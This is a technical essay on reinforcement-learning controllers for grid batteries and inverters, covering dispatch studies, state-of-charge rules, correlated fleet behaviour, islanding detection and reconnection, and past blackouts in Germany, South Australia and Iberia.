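A battery controller needs a separate temperature cutoff even if its reward penalizes overheating. Chen and colleagues subtract $100 from the reward for each degree above 45 °C in an hourly step. Their 2.5 MW battery could earn $125 by discharging for an hour at $60 per MWh, after subtracting $10 per MWh for wear. The controller would therefore still gain $25 if discharging heated the battery to 46 °C. They recorded no excessive temperatures in their tests, but they don't claim a formal safety guarantee.

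### How learned dispatch has performed

Recent studies give little reason to prefer reinforcement learning to conventional planning for a single battery. Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, simulated a 200 kWh battery using a year of data from a commercial site in Portugal. Electricity there cost €0.20 per kWh at peak times and €0.09 at night.

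An optimiser given each day's actual demand and solar output in advance saved €7,734, or 24.6% of the annual bill. A second optimiser, which used the previous day's values as its forecast, saved 99.2% as much. The learned policy, trained with soft actor-critic, raised the bill by €1,284 compared with having no battery.

The learned policy did this badly on the same year of data it had trained on. Hussain and colleagues attribute the poor result to the policy's lack of forecasts, limited training and a reward based on immediate cost. The last explanation is only partly convincing, because their discount factor of 0.999 still gives savings made a day later about 91% of their full value. The fixed tariff also made the task unusually easy for the optimisers, which had to forecast demand and sunshine but not prices.

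Chen and colleagues compared a learned policy with several conventional methods on New York market data. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The main conventional method was model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model, carries out the first step and then plans again. The table shows average profit per two-week test for a 2.5 MW, 10 MWh battery.

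| Method | February–March 2020 | April–June 2020, with smaller price differences |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with a cost for wear | $36.77 | $22.94 |
| PPO with forecast-based advice | $30.59 | $18.04 |
| Leaving the battery idle | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed price rule | −$244.98 | −$258.60 |
| MPC with no cost for wear | −$400.11 | −$685.51 |

MPC earned slightly more than PPO in both periods, though in the second the gap was smaller than the variation between PPO training runs. Including battery wear in the objective mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Both methods traded very little. In the second period, PPO moved about 2.2 MWh in two weeks, less than a quarter of the battery's capacity, so the test shows little about how PPO would manage a battery that is heavily used every day.

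PPO committed no violations with both safety layers in place, but the layers prevented many infeasible actions. When Chen and colleagues removed the filter that hides impossible actions, the policy chose an infeasible action in about 2,260 of 6,720 decisions in the second period, and the other layer corrected them. With both layers removed, the simulated battery's power changed faster than allowed about 23 times.

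Vemula and Gajula studied a harder problem, in which home batteries in Texas trade on the market but must also power the house for the first five hours of an outage. Keeping 20% of the charge in reserve met this requirement in 75.0% of simulated outages in Houston in 2024. A rule that raised the reserve when the forecast risk of outages was high met it in 86.5% and earned about $10 more per home per year, but the increase in the share of outages covered could be due to chance.

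Coverage ranged from 31.1% to 96.3% across ten PPO policies trained with a penalty for broken promises. All ten earned less than the fixed 20% reserve, and three also protected homes less often. Coverage varied so much that knowing a policy was trained with this penalty would give a buyer very little idea of whether it would keep homes powered.

High prices and power cuts can also coincide. From 2021 to 2025, Texas had 107 days with prices of at least $1,000 per MWh and 28 days with at least 250,000 customers without power. Four days had both, compared with 1.6 expected if the two were unrelated, and all four were during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. For a policy that responds to price, the incentive to empty a home battery is strongest on such days. Storm warnings help only if they come early enough. Of 41 mass outages, only 19.5% came with enough continuous warning to charge every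 type of battery in the study.

None of these three studies tested reserves sold to a grid operator, so tests like those on the Portuguese and New York data could miss the 12-minute failure.

### Rules on state of charge in California and Texas

In summer 2022, CAISO introduced a minimum state of charge for batteries on days when its day-ahead plan showed a shortage. Operators picked the critical hours, and the market software kept enough energy in the batteries for those hours. The rule expired in September 2023. Operators can now order a battery to hold its charge and pay the owner for missed sales, and owners can set a range for the charge at the end of each hour. Other constraints reserve energy for emergency grid services that the owner has already sold.

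Some battery capacity is still missing when the grid needs it. California pays power plants and batteries to be available at times of high demand. On the five days with the highest demand in 2024, about 34% of the battery capacity under such contracts was unavailable between 9 and 10 pm. This included 13 percentage points that owners had offered below the market price but the market hadn't used. CAISO, the state's grid operator, lists low charge among the possible reasons but can't say how much each one contributed. Between 7 and 8 pm, the batteries' schedules exceeded their full contracted capacity. *Department of Market Monitoring Update* (Hildebrandt, 2025) also finds that most of the capacity is available in the most critical hours but that some lacks enough charge.

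In Texas, ERCOT wanted a rule requiring batteries to hold enough energy for the reserves they sell. An early version could have stranded energy by making a battery hold its charge during the shortage it was meant to relieve. ERCOT (2023) therefore proposed that, for two types of reserve, the required energy should fall steadily over the hour. A battery with a 50 MW obligation would need 50 MWh at the start, 25 MWh halfway through and nothing at the end. With only 10 MWh stored, it would comply only in the last 12 minutes.

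Battery operators objected to ERCOT's state of charge rules. *NPRR Comments* (2023) argued that ERCOT hadn't shown any harm to reliability, and Energy-Storage.news' *Revised ERCOT state of charge rules an improvement but still impact availability* reports complaints that no other kind of plant has its fuel monitored so closely. It also reports ERCOT's concern that existing penalties for failing to hold enough charge were too small. The trade press has reported that some Texas batteries occasionally failed to deliver power they had sold as reserve, but gives no figure for how often.

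In January 2024 the state regulator sent the rule back and asked for its compliance requirements to be removed (ERCOT, *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186*, 2024). It approved the rest in April. According to ERCOT (2024), companies that represent batteries now have to report each battery's planned charge at the start of each hour, along with its minimum and maximum charge. A further change, planned for 27 June 2024, makes the real-time dispatch software account for the energy a battery needs for its reserves (ERCOT, *Additional Details for Implementation of NPRR1186*, 2024). A rule approved in 2026 adds state of charge to ERCOT's monitor of reserve capacity.

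These measures should reveal a planned shortfall, like the one in the example, before the emergency begins. They can't reveal an error in the estimated charge, because the operator sees the same wrong number that the policy uses.

### When a fleet reverses at once

Forty 50 MW batteries can together draw or supply 2,000 MW. If they switch from full charging to full discharging at the same time, the balance between supply and demand changes by 4,000 MW. The Continental European grid, which connects more than twenty countries, holds reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

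Suppose the grid has 300,000 MW of generation running and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. An unexpected surplus of 4,000 MW would initially raise frequency by about 0.08 Hz per second. Without any response, frequency would go from 50 to 50.2 Hz in 2.4 seconds. If the same batteries took 15 minutes to reverse, the change would be about 270 MW per minute, which other plants could follow.

Large, coordinated changes in battery output are dangerous when they are sudden and operators don't expect them, but planned ones are normal. California's batteries, for example, charge around midday and discharge in the evening, with average output peaking at about 9,100 MW in 2025, according to CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring 2025 annual report on market issues and performance* (2026).

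Decisions don't have to match perfectly to cause trouble. Suppose each of the forty batteries is equally likely to be charging or discharging at full power. For n batteries of power P and a correlation ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the fleet's output is

P √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between batteries | Standard deviation of fleet output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 316 MW |
| 0.1 | 700 MW |
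| 0.5 | 1,432 MW |
| 1 | 2,000 MW |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the typical swing. A test of one battery can't detect this, because each battery behaves the same way in every row of the table.

Shared prices are the most obvious reason batteries' actions become correlated. If forty controllers have learned to discharge above $80, a price rise from $79 to $81 triggers all of them. Market prices change at fixed times, so the batteries may also act in the same second.

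The fleet's response changes the next price, creating a feedback loop like that of a voltage controller. Suppose the price would be $60 without the fleet, the fleet discharges 60 MW for every dollar above $50 and charges 60 MW for every dollar below it, and each extra 100 MW of supply lowers the price by $2. If the batteries always respond to the previous price, successive prices are $60, $48, $62.40, $45.12 and $65.86. Each swing is 20% larger than the last. With half as many batteries, the price would settle. Markets that collect bids avoid this loop by calculating prices and dispatch together, but batteries that respond to a published price without bidding can still create it.

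The three studies above used fixed tariffs or historical prices, so a policy could sell any amount during training without lowering the price, which can hide the problem. Vemula and Gajula acknowledge this limit and also note that their model leaves out grid frequency.

A shared forecast can make batteries act alike even when their owners use different policies. If most owners buy the same forecast and it fails to predict an evening of low wind, most of the batteries will sell their energy too early and be empty at the same time. A reserve spread over forty sites then offers much less protection than forty independent reserves would.

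Shared suppliers and central software can also spread one error across many batteries. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, expect outside providers to develop most of the AI that utilities use, and think smaller utilities are especially likely to buy finished products. In Vemula and Gajula's design, one policy chooses a single reserve multiplier for the whole fleet, so a multiplier that is too low reduces the reserve in every home.

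A faulty update could be worse if it reversed the meaning of positive and negative power. A fleet ordered to supply 2,000 MW would then draw 2,000 MW, leaving the grid 4,000 MW short of the plan. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu builds China's most comprehensive energy-storage management system* (2025) describes a single regional system that already manages more than 7,600 MW of new storage. Switching all of it from discharging to charging at full power would create a shortfall of about 15,200 MW, almost 10% of the province's record demand. The announcement doesn't mention learned dispatch.

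Operators can reduce the risk by limiting how fast each battery changes power, adding random delays, and installing updates on a few batteries first. Random delays help keep batteries from all responding to a price change at once, but they don't fix a sign error that makes every battery charge when it should discharge, and vice versa.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

In 2011, Germany discovered that thousands of megawatts of solar power could disconnect at once because the inverters all had the same fixed frequency limit. They used conventional automation, not learned controllers.

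German rules from 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to disconnect immediately if frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This was a sensible response to surplus generation while there was too little solar power to matter. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31,000 MW of solar power, about 70% of it on the low-voltage network, according to Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys.

*Grid-related ancillary services*, published by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that about 9,000 MW of solar power could have shut down together. Döring gives a worst case of about 14,000 MW. If a surplus of 3,000 MW had pushed frequency to 50.2 Hz, losing 9,000 MW would have turned it into a shortage of 6,000 MW, twice the available reserve. Frequency in Germany reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006, but there was too little solar power then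 for the shutdown setting to cause such a shortage.

BMWi reports that wind, biomass and other small plants with a total capacity of 27,000 MW would also disconnect if the grid frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. A power shortage caused by the solar limit could therefore have led to a much larger one.

New solar systems could use safer settings from April 2011 and had to use them from January 2012. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German network technology forum FNN, considered two kinds of change for older systems. Inverters could reduce their output gradually as frequency rose, or different types could switch off at different frequencies. Staggering the limits spreads the loss of output over a range of frequencies, although each inverter still switches off at a single limit.

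Changing the settings was slow because technicians had to visit most of the sites. An ordinance that took effect on 26 July 2012 required owners to cooperate, and network operators had until the end of 2014 to finish. Döring estimated that about 400,000 systems needed the change, that it would cost up to €175 million, and that 8,500 to 11,000 systems could feasibly be changed each month. At that pace the work would take at least 36 months, but the ordinance allowed 29. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that only about half were done by August 2014 and attributes delays to the number of companies and owners involved.

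Solar inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output in stages since 2018. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that this has already helped steady the frequency in real events. The article also mentions a warning from Germany's information security office that dependence on Chinese inverters could expose the power supply to interference.

German engineers could identify the problem from the 50.2 Hz limit in a published rule and a rough figure for how much solar capacity followed it. A fleet of learned policies might share a switching point that nobody wrote down. Engineers would have to run copies of the policies together in simulation, over a wide range of prices, forecasts and states of charge, to find it. They could fix it much faster than in Germany if the batteries accept remote updates, but a faulty update could spread just as quickly.

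## Separating from the main grid, running alone and reconnecting

An operator may plan an island, for example to keep a hospital supplied during a storm. Controllers then have to keep frequency and voltage steady and later reconnect to the main grid at the right moment. An island can also form unplanned, when a breaker opens and the local inverters keep running without anyone noticing. In that case, the inverters usually have to detect the separation and shut down.

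### Why a balanced island is hard to detect

When the breaker opens, power stops flowing through it. Voltage and frequency in the island change sharply if the flow was large, but hardly at all if local generation almost equalled local load.

Passive detection methods only take measurements, and disconnect the inverter when the voltage, frequency, phase or waveform becomes abnormal. If solar inverters supply constant power to loads that behave like electric heaters, which draw power in proportion to the square of the voltage, the voltage after separation settles at √(generation/load) pu. An inverter that trips below 0.88 or above 1.10 pu would then miss any island in which generation is between 77% and 121% of load.

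Frequency is usually a better clue. If the inverters supply no reactive power, the island's frequency moves to the point where motors and other inductive loads absorb exactly what the capacitors supply:

f = f₀ √(Q_L/Q_C)

Here Q_L is the reactive power that the loads absorb at the normal frequency f₀, and Q_C is what the capacitors supply at that frequency. On a 60 Hz grid, a Q_L that is 2% larger than Q_C raises the frequency to 60.6 Hz. With trip limits of 59.3 and 60.5 Hz, the inverter would fail to detect the island only if the two matched within about 2%. The range of mismatches that a method can't detect is called its non-detection zone.

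Active methods of detecting an island make small disturbances and measure the response. One inverter can easily shift the frequency of a small island but can barely affect that of the main grid. In a common version, the inverter pushes frequency further in whichever direction it has already drifted. If this multiplies the drift by 1.05 in every cycle, a drift of 0.01 Hz grows to 0.5 Hz in about 80 cycles, or 1.3 seconds, and the inverter trips. The method relies on the kind of growing feedback loop that a voltage controller has to avoid.

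The main US standard for connecting local generation, IEEE 1547-2018, requires local generators to detect an unplanned island and trip within 2 seconds. Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram (2022) explain in *A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* that the utility and the generator's operator can agree to extend this limit to up to 5 seconds. After tripping, the equipment stays off for five minutes by default. They add that a balanced island is more likely when a crew opens a switch for maintenance than when a fault opens it, because the fault disturbs voltage and frequency.

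Conventional islanding detection already does well in the laboratory. Narang and colleagues report that Hoke and colleagues tested three commercial inverters 50 times each, and the longest island lasted 711 milliseconds. In another 244 tests with all three inverters running together, the longest lasted 632 milliseconds. Detection is slower when different kinds of equipment share an island. In simulations by Ropp and colleagues that combined inverters with different detection methods, sometimes alongside rotating generators, some islands lasted more than 2 seconds. A learned detector would be most useful in these mixed islands.

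### Missed islands and false alarms

An undetected island can leave a line live when a repair crew believes it is dead. Cullen, Thornycroft and Collinson estimated in 2002 that a person's risk of electric shock from islanded solar systems is about one in a billion per year, compared with one in a million from existing hazards. Narang and colleagues caution that such studies are two decades old and report finding none more recent. An undetected island can also damage equipment when the main grid reconnects.

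A false alarm disconnects generation from a healthy grid. False alarms are most likely during a fault or a sudden change in load, when the grid may need that generation most.

Published islanding detectors have high reported accuracy. In *Islanding Detection for Active Distribution Networks Using WaveNet+UNet Classifier*, Alizadeh, Zarei and Shateri (2024) adapted a neural network designed to generate audio. A second network removes noise from the voltage and frequency data, which the first then classifies 10 milliseconds at a time. They simulated a small power network with solar panels, a wind turbine and a diesel generator, varying the load, switching capacitors and applying faults on the main grid. Of the 3,080 cases, 2,211 were islands. Accuracy exceeded 98% even when the noise had a tenth of the signal's power.

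Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error the detector makes. An accuracy of 98% across all 3,080 cases would mean about 62 errors. If all of them were missed islands, the detector would miss 2.8% of islands. If all were false alarms, it would disconnect generation in 7% of the cases without an island. Islands make up 72% of this data, a far higher share than on a real feeder, so a detector that reported an island every time would score 72%.

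On a real feeder, a detector that classifies consecutive 10-millisecond windows makes 8.6 million decisions a day, so one false alarm per million would mean about nine a day. Requiring 20 positive results in a row would take only 0.2 seconds and remove most random errors, but it wouldn't prevent false alarms from a disturbance that looks like an island for longer than that.

False alarms are more dangerous if many inverters use the same detector. Suppose the detector mistakes 2% of faults for islanding, and each fault affects 1,000 MW of inverters. If the inverters' errors are independent, each fault disconnects about 20 MW. If they all measure a similar waveform and make the same error, one fault in 50 disconnects all 1,000 MW and the rest disconnect nothing. The average loss is the same in both cases, but only losing all 1,000 MW at once threatens the grid.

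Other studies report even faster detection. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) lists detectors that took 5 to 15 milliseconds in real-time or hardware-in-the-loop tests, and others with non-detection zones close to zero. In *Event-Triggered Islanding in Inverter-Based Grids* (2023), several models vote on the state of the grid, using 54 measurements for a Canadian urban feeder. The results exclude communication delays because the study assumes the inverter controllers already have the measurements. That assumption is reasonable for an inverter's own readings, but combining readings from several sites would take longer.

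Results for networks that a detector hasn't trained on are much harder to find. Alizadeh and colleagues generated all their cases on one simulated network. On a weaker feeder, switching a capacitor bank causes a larger jump in voltage, which a detector trained elsewhere might mistake for islanding. A utility would need to see the two error rates separately, measured on feeders that supplied none of the training data.

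### How fast frequency falls in an island

An island has far less inertia than a continental grid, so the same shortfall in megawatts changes its frequency much faster. The earlier formula for the initial rate of change used the lost share of generation. With the shortfall ΔP in megawatts instead, it becomes

ΔP × f₀ / (2HS)

where S is the rating of the island's generators in MVA. For an island with S = 100 MVA, an inertia constant H of 2 seconds and a shortfall of 20 MW at 50 Hz, this gives 20 × 50 / (2 × 2 × 100), or 2.5 Hz per second. Without any response, frequency would reach 49 Hz in 0.4 seconds and 47 Hz in 1.2 seconds, ignoring the small fall in demand as motors slow down.

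If a battery supplies the missing 20 MW after 0.2 seconds, frequency stops falling at 49.5 Hz and stays there, because supply and demand are equal again. Another 5 MW would raise it by about 0.6 Hz per second. The battery can't stop the fall or raise the frequency if it is already empty.

An ordinary islanding detector is too slow to trigger the battery's response. The longest detection time in the laboratory tests was 711 milliseconds, and frequency would fall by almost 1.8 Hz in that time. A battery that responds automatically to local frequency can act without islanding detection. In a planned island, the breaker can also send a signal as it opens.

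Disconnecting some customers is another way to restore the balance. A learned policy could choose them in advance, updating the list every minute as demand and solar output change, and a conventional relay could disconnect them when the breaker opens. The policy then doesn't have to act quickly, but its list can still be out of date. If imports have risen from 20 to 30 MW since the last update, the island is still 10 MW short after the relay acts, and frequency falls by 1.25 Hz per second.

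### From grid-following to grid-forming

If an island has only grid-following inverters, they copy a voltage wave that they produce themselves, and its frequency can drift. One of them, usually one connected to a battery, therefore has to become grid-forming.

To switch modes, the inverter starts its own voltage wave at the last valid voltage and phase, then supplies whatever current the loads draw. If it switches too late, voltage or frequency may already have crossed a trip limit. If it switches while the breaker is still closed and holds a fixed frequency, any difference from the main grid's frequency makes their phases drift apart. A difference of 0.1 Hz would shift them apart by 36 degrees every second and soon overload the inverter.

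Many designs avoid the switch by running the inverter as grid-forming all the time, with a frequency that falls slightly as its output rises. For example, a 20 MW battery might lower its frequency by 0.5 Hz between zero and full output. The main grid's frequency determines the battery's output while the two are connected. In an island, the battery's output follows the load, and the frequency changes with it. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s grid-forming battery storage pipeline extends to nearly a hundred projects* reports that Australia's main electricity market had ten grid-forming battery sites operating in 2025, with a combined output of 1,070 MW.

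Researchers have proposed learned controllers for the stages that follow. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fast Frequency Control in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (Stanojev, Kundacina and colleagues, 2020) describes a central RL controller that collects the generators' frequencies after a disturbance and adjusts the output of grid-forming inverters to keep frequency from crossing preset limits. In the 100 MVA island, frequency would fall by another 0.25 Hz for every 0.1 seconds of communication delay, so a central controller would need very fast links or a local response that acts first.

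*Adaptive Intelligent Secondary Control of Microgrids Using a Biologically-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers secondary control, a slower stage that returns voltage and frequency to normal after the first automatic response. The study simulated a small grid that disconnects from the main grid after 0.2 seconds, and compared the RL controller with a neural network, a conventional controller and no secondary control. An operational controller would also need to handle unplanned separations at any level of load and stored energy.

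### Reconnecting at the right moment

Before the breaker closes, the island and the main grid need nearly the same voltage, frequency and phase. Phase is the hardest to match because it keeps changing if the frequencies differ at all. If both voltages have magnitude V and differ in phase by δ, the voltage across the open breaker is 2V sin(δ/2). The table shows the current that flows when the breaker closes if the reactance between the two sides is 0.2 pu.

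| Phase difference | Voltage across the breaker (pu) | Current on closing (pu) |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 2.6 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 10.0 |

The sudden current jerks motors and generators into line with the grid, which can damage shafts, blowers and pumps. A voltage mismatch has a milder effect. With the phases aligned, a 5% voltage difference would cause a current of 0.25 pu, almost all of it reactive.

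The controller also has to allow for the time the breaker takes to close. If the island runs 0.5 Hz faster than the main grid, the phase difference changes by 180 degrees per second. A breaker that takes 0.08 seconds to close must therefore get its command about 14 degrees before the two sides are in phase. The one-millisecond clock error described earlier, which shifts a measured angle by 21.6 degrees on a 60 Hz grid, would by itself cause a current of almost 1.9 pu when the breaker closes.

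A learned controller could easily reconnect two grids while they are out of phase if its reward favours quick reconnection and its simulator only calculates steady power flows. Such a simulator joins the grids instantly and leaves out the surge caused by the phase difference, so closing the breaker at a difference of 60 degrees scores as well as closing it at zero. The usual safeguard is a synchronism-check relay, a conventional device that blocks the breaker from closing until the voltage, frequency and phase of the two grids are close enough.

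An unplanned island can reconnect without any such check. Many feeders have a recloser, a switch that opens during a fault and closes again automatically, often within a second, because many faults clear by themselves. If an undetected island runs 0.5 Hz fast, it is half a cycle out of phase with the main grid after one second. The recloser could then close at the worst possible moment even though the inverters are complying with the 2-second limit. Narang and colleagues discuss several remedies, including making the recloser wait more than 2 seconds, blocking it while the line beyond it is live, and sending the generators a direct signal to trip. Waiting longer prolongs every short outage on the feeder.

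### Detecting islands without dropping out during faults

Inverters have to disconnect quickly when an unplanned island forms but stay connected through brief disturbances on the main grid. The two situations can look the same at first because both may begin with a sudden change in voltage or frequency.

Wider trip limits help an inverter ride through disturbances but make islands harder to detect. In the earlier example, with limits of 59.3 and 60.5 Hz, an island goes undetected only if reactive power supply and demand match within about 2%. With limits of 57 and 62 Hz, it can go undetected when demand is up to 10% below supply or 7% above it, which makes the non-detection zone about four times as wide. In the experiments by Hoke and colleagues, turning on ride-through made the longest islands last slightly longer.

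IEEE 1547 lets an inverter stop riding through a disturbance once it detects an island. This is reasonable when the island is real, but a false alarm also overrides ride-through. A learned detector should therefore take longer to decide, within the time available. Protection cleared the faults at Hornsea and Blue Cut within 0.1 seconds. A detector that decides after 10 milliseconds may have data only from the fault itself, but after 0.3 seconds the fault has usually cleared, while an island would still be present. If the recloser waits one second, deciding at 0.3 seconds leaves 0.7 seconds to confirm the island and disconnect. The very fast detection times reported in the literature are of little use if they come with more false alarms.

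### The South Australian blackout of September 2016

On 28 September 2016, wind farms in South Australia stopped riding through faults because of a limit that the grid operator didn't know about. The state separated from the rest of the grid and lost all power within about a second. None of the automation involved used learned controllers. The main account is the Australian Energy Market Operator's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017).

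Just before the event, the state was using 1,826 MW. Wind supplied 883 MW of this, gas 330 MW, and imports from neighbouring Victoria 613 MW. Tornadoes then brought down three transmission lines. Between 4:16 and 4:18 pm, five faults caused six voltage dips. Protection systems cleared all the faults on time, and each dip by itself was mild enough for the wind turbines to ride through.

However, many turbines also counted the dips. If there were too many within two minutes, the turbines disconnected or stopped producing to avoid mechanical stress and overheating.

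| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | What happened | Limit after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, The Bluff, North Brown Hill, Clements Gap | 2 | Most turbines dropped out after the third dip | 6 at some, 15 to 19 at others |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | Stopped after the sixth dip | 20 |
| Waterloo | 10 | Kept running | Unchanged |

A ninth wind farm, Mt Millar, had no such counter, but its turbines cut their output to zero during a dip and then recovered at only 8 MW per second. Together, the nine wind farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

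AEMO hadn't known about the counters because they were missing from the simulation models it had received for the wind farms. Tests hadn't revealed them either. Deliberately causing a fault on a live grid is risky, so the operator usually checks ride-through by recording how plants respond to real faults, and nobody had reported a problem with repeated ones. A controller trained on those models would have learned to act as if the wind farms could survive any number of dips. A policy with internal memory could also acquire a similar limit during training without an engineer writing it down, and tests with one fault at a time wouldn't find it.

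The missing power came from Victoria through the Heywood interconnector, a pair of transmission lines. AEMO had been running it to stay stable if South Australia lost 260 MW of generation. After the much larger loss, the flow reached about 890 MW, voltages collapsed, and the two grids began to slip out of phase. A relay designed for this situation disconnected both lines. AEMO concluded that the relay had worked correctly and that the state would have stayed connected if the wind farms had kept producing.

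South Australia had survived similar separations before, when it had more spinning generators. The rate of fall in the table comes from the formula above, with the peak flow as the shortfall and the inertia in MW-seconds as HS.

| Date | Peak flow from Victoria | Inertia | Estimated initial fall in frequency | Supply lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 950 MW | 10,693 MW-seconds | 2.2 Hz per second | 1,130 MW |
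| 8 March 2004 | 825 MW | 7,617 MW-seconds | 2.7 Hz per second | 650 MW |
| 14 March 2005 | 900 MW | 11,127 MW-seconds | 2.0 Hz per second | 580 MW |
| 28 September 2016 | 890 MW | 3,000 MW-seconds | 7.4 Hz per second | All |

In the three earlier cases, automatic load shedding disconnected enough customers to save the island. The scheme starts at 49 Hz and takes 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to disconnect each block of customers. When frequency falls at 7.4 Hz per second, a block that triggers at 48 Hz and takes 0.2 seconds disconnects at about 46.5 Hz. Generators don't have to stay connected below 47 Hz, and the three largest gas units tripped about half a second after the separation. Faster load shedding might not have been enough, because AEMO estimates that the island would still have had about 800 MW of demand, possibly more than the remaining generators could supply.

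The blackout affected about 850,000 customers. By midnight, operators had restored 80 to 90% of the load they could reconnect, but the last customers did not get power back until 11 October.

AGL, which ran some of the wind farms, said they had performed as designed and met the required standards. This is compatible with AEMO's findings, since the standards had no specific minimum requirement that would have prevented the loss. The state's treasurer told the Parliament of South Australia (2017) that, according to AEMO's head, complex control software had also stopped coal and gas generators from riding through voltage disturbances in earlier events.

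The wind farm operators raised the limits within months, which suggests that the old settings were stricter than the equipment needed. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults occurred within two seconds, and every running wind farm that had previously allowed only two dips stayed connected.

Other changes made a future island easier to stabilise. AEMO now has to limit imports through Heywood so that frequency would fall by no more than 3 Hz per second if the interconnector tripped. With the inertia available in 2016, this limit would have capped the flow at about 360 MW. ESIG's *Transition to fewer synchronous generators* also lists a 100 MW battery at Hornsdale, a 30 MW grid-forming battery at Dalrymple and four synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that supply inertia and reactive power without generating active power. In *Efficient provision of inertia* (2025), the Australian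 Energy Market Commission decided against a separate market for inertia, partly because it expects such equipment to provide far more than the minimum.

The condensers have allowed South Australia to run with fewer conventional generators, and the minimum fell from four large units to two in 2021. AEMO's *Reduction of Minimum Synchronous Generators in South Australia* (2025) found that one unit is enough when the network is intact and demand is above 600 MW. WattClarity (2025) reproduces the September 2025 notice announcing the conditions for running just one. An islanded South Australia may still need two, because wind and solar output can fall faster than cold gas plants can start. Simulations suggest that grid-following inverters could track the condensers' voltage wave with no conventional generator running. In August 2025, AEMO still required at least one generator until it had tested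 this on the real grid or a second major interconnector was fully in service.

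## How a local control error spreads into a blackout

In South Australia, nine wind farms cut their output and the whole state lost power, even though the relay that separated it from Victoria worked correctly. Other large blackouts follow a similar course, which engineers call a cascade. A fault or control error pushes voltage, current or frequency past a limit, protection disconnects some equipment, and the disconnection pushes other equipment past its limits.

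Protection can spread an error because each relay responds only to its own measurement. It has no information about how disconnecting its equipment will affect the rest of the grid.

### An overvoltage cascade, step by step

Many generators absorb reactive power, which holds down the voltage around them. When one trips, the grid loses that absorption along with its active power, and the voltage at neighbouring plants rises.

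Suppose the voltage in one area rises by 0.01 pu for every 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of reactive power absorption it loses. The voltage starts at 1.085 pu. A faulty controller then absorbs 60 MVAr less than it should, which raises the voltage to 1.091 pu. Four nearby plants have relays with slightly different limits.

| Plant | Trips above (pu) | Reactive power it absorbs | Voltage before its trip (pu) | Voltage after its trip (pu) |
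|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.09 | 100 MVAr | 1.091 | 1.101 |
| B | 1.10 | 150 MVAr | 1.101 | 1.116 |
| C | 1.11 | 150 MVAr | 1.116 | 1.131 |
| D | 1.12 | 200 MVAr | 1.131 | 1.151 |

The controller's 60 MVAr error raised the voltage by 0.006 pu, and the four trips added ten times as much. Nothing would have tripped if the error had been 40 MVAr or if the voltage had started at 1.05 pu.

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, express this as a ratio for each pair of plants. When one plant trips, the ratio for another plant is

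K = SQ / (nh)

Here Q is the reactive power the tripped plant was absorbing, and S is how much the transmission voltage near the second plant rises per unit of lost absorption. n is the turns ratio of the second plant's transformer, and h is the margin left before that plant's relay reaches its limit. If K is 1 or more, the relay reaches the limit. For plant B in the example, with n = 1, the rise is 0.010 and the margin is 0.009, so K is 1.1.

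The transformer ratio matters because many relays measure voltage on the plant's side of the transformer. With n = 0.98, a transmission voltage of 1.08 pu becomes 1.102 pu at the relay. A relay set to 1.10 pu can trip the plant while the transmission grid is still within its limits.

### The race between relays and controls

Many relays start a timer when the voltage crosses their limit, and trip only if the voltage stays above a reset level until the timer runs out. A control that absorbs reactive power quickly enough can therefore stop a cascade.

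After plant A trips, the voltage is 1.101 pu. If plant B's relay resets as soon as the voltage falls below 1.10 pu, absorbing a little over 10 MVAr would keep plant B from tripping. If the relay resets only at 98% of its limit, or 1.078 pu, the control has to absorb about 230 MVAr in the same time.

In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) calculated how much fast reactive power four simulated grids would need. They used conventional optimisation, not a learned controller. They assumed that a plant takes 100 milliseconds to change its reactive power, and that a STATCOM, a device built only to supply or absorb reactive power, takes 20. When relays tripped within 20 milliseconds, each grid had between 6 and 15 combinations of plant and event in which no control could act in time. When the relay delay was 160 milliseconds, the available controls could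 keep every plant from tripping.

The team then tested the calculated actions in more detailed simulations of 108 events. The actions prevented every trip during the first two seconds, compared with 1,363 trips when no action was taken. These simulations used relays that reset at their limit. With relays that reset at 98% of the limit, the same actions left 53 trips on one grid and 33 on another.

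### Line overloads and frequency collapse

A line overload spreads when the line trips and its active power shifts to other lines. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 400 MW and can safely carry 500 MW. If one trips, the other two carry 600 MW each. If a second trips, the last line has to carry 1,200 MW. Overloaded wires usually take minutes to overheat, so operators may have time to redirect the power, but relays can shorten that time by disconnecting lines sooner. NERC (2022) lists cascades in which relays disconnected critical lines during power swings, and others in which low voltage tripped generators.

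In a frequency collapse, the loss of generation lowers frequency until other generators reach their limits and trip, which worsens the shortage. South Australia's grid collapsed this way after it separated from Victoria.

| Cascade | Effect of each trip | Usual speed | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage | Removes reactive absorption and raises nearby voltage | Tenths of a second to seconds | Fast absorption of reactive power |
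| Line overload | Moves active power onto other lines | Minutes at first, then seconds | Redirecting power, disconnecting demand |
| Frequency collapse | Widens the shortage of active power | Seconds | Reserves, disconnecting demand |

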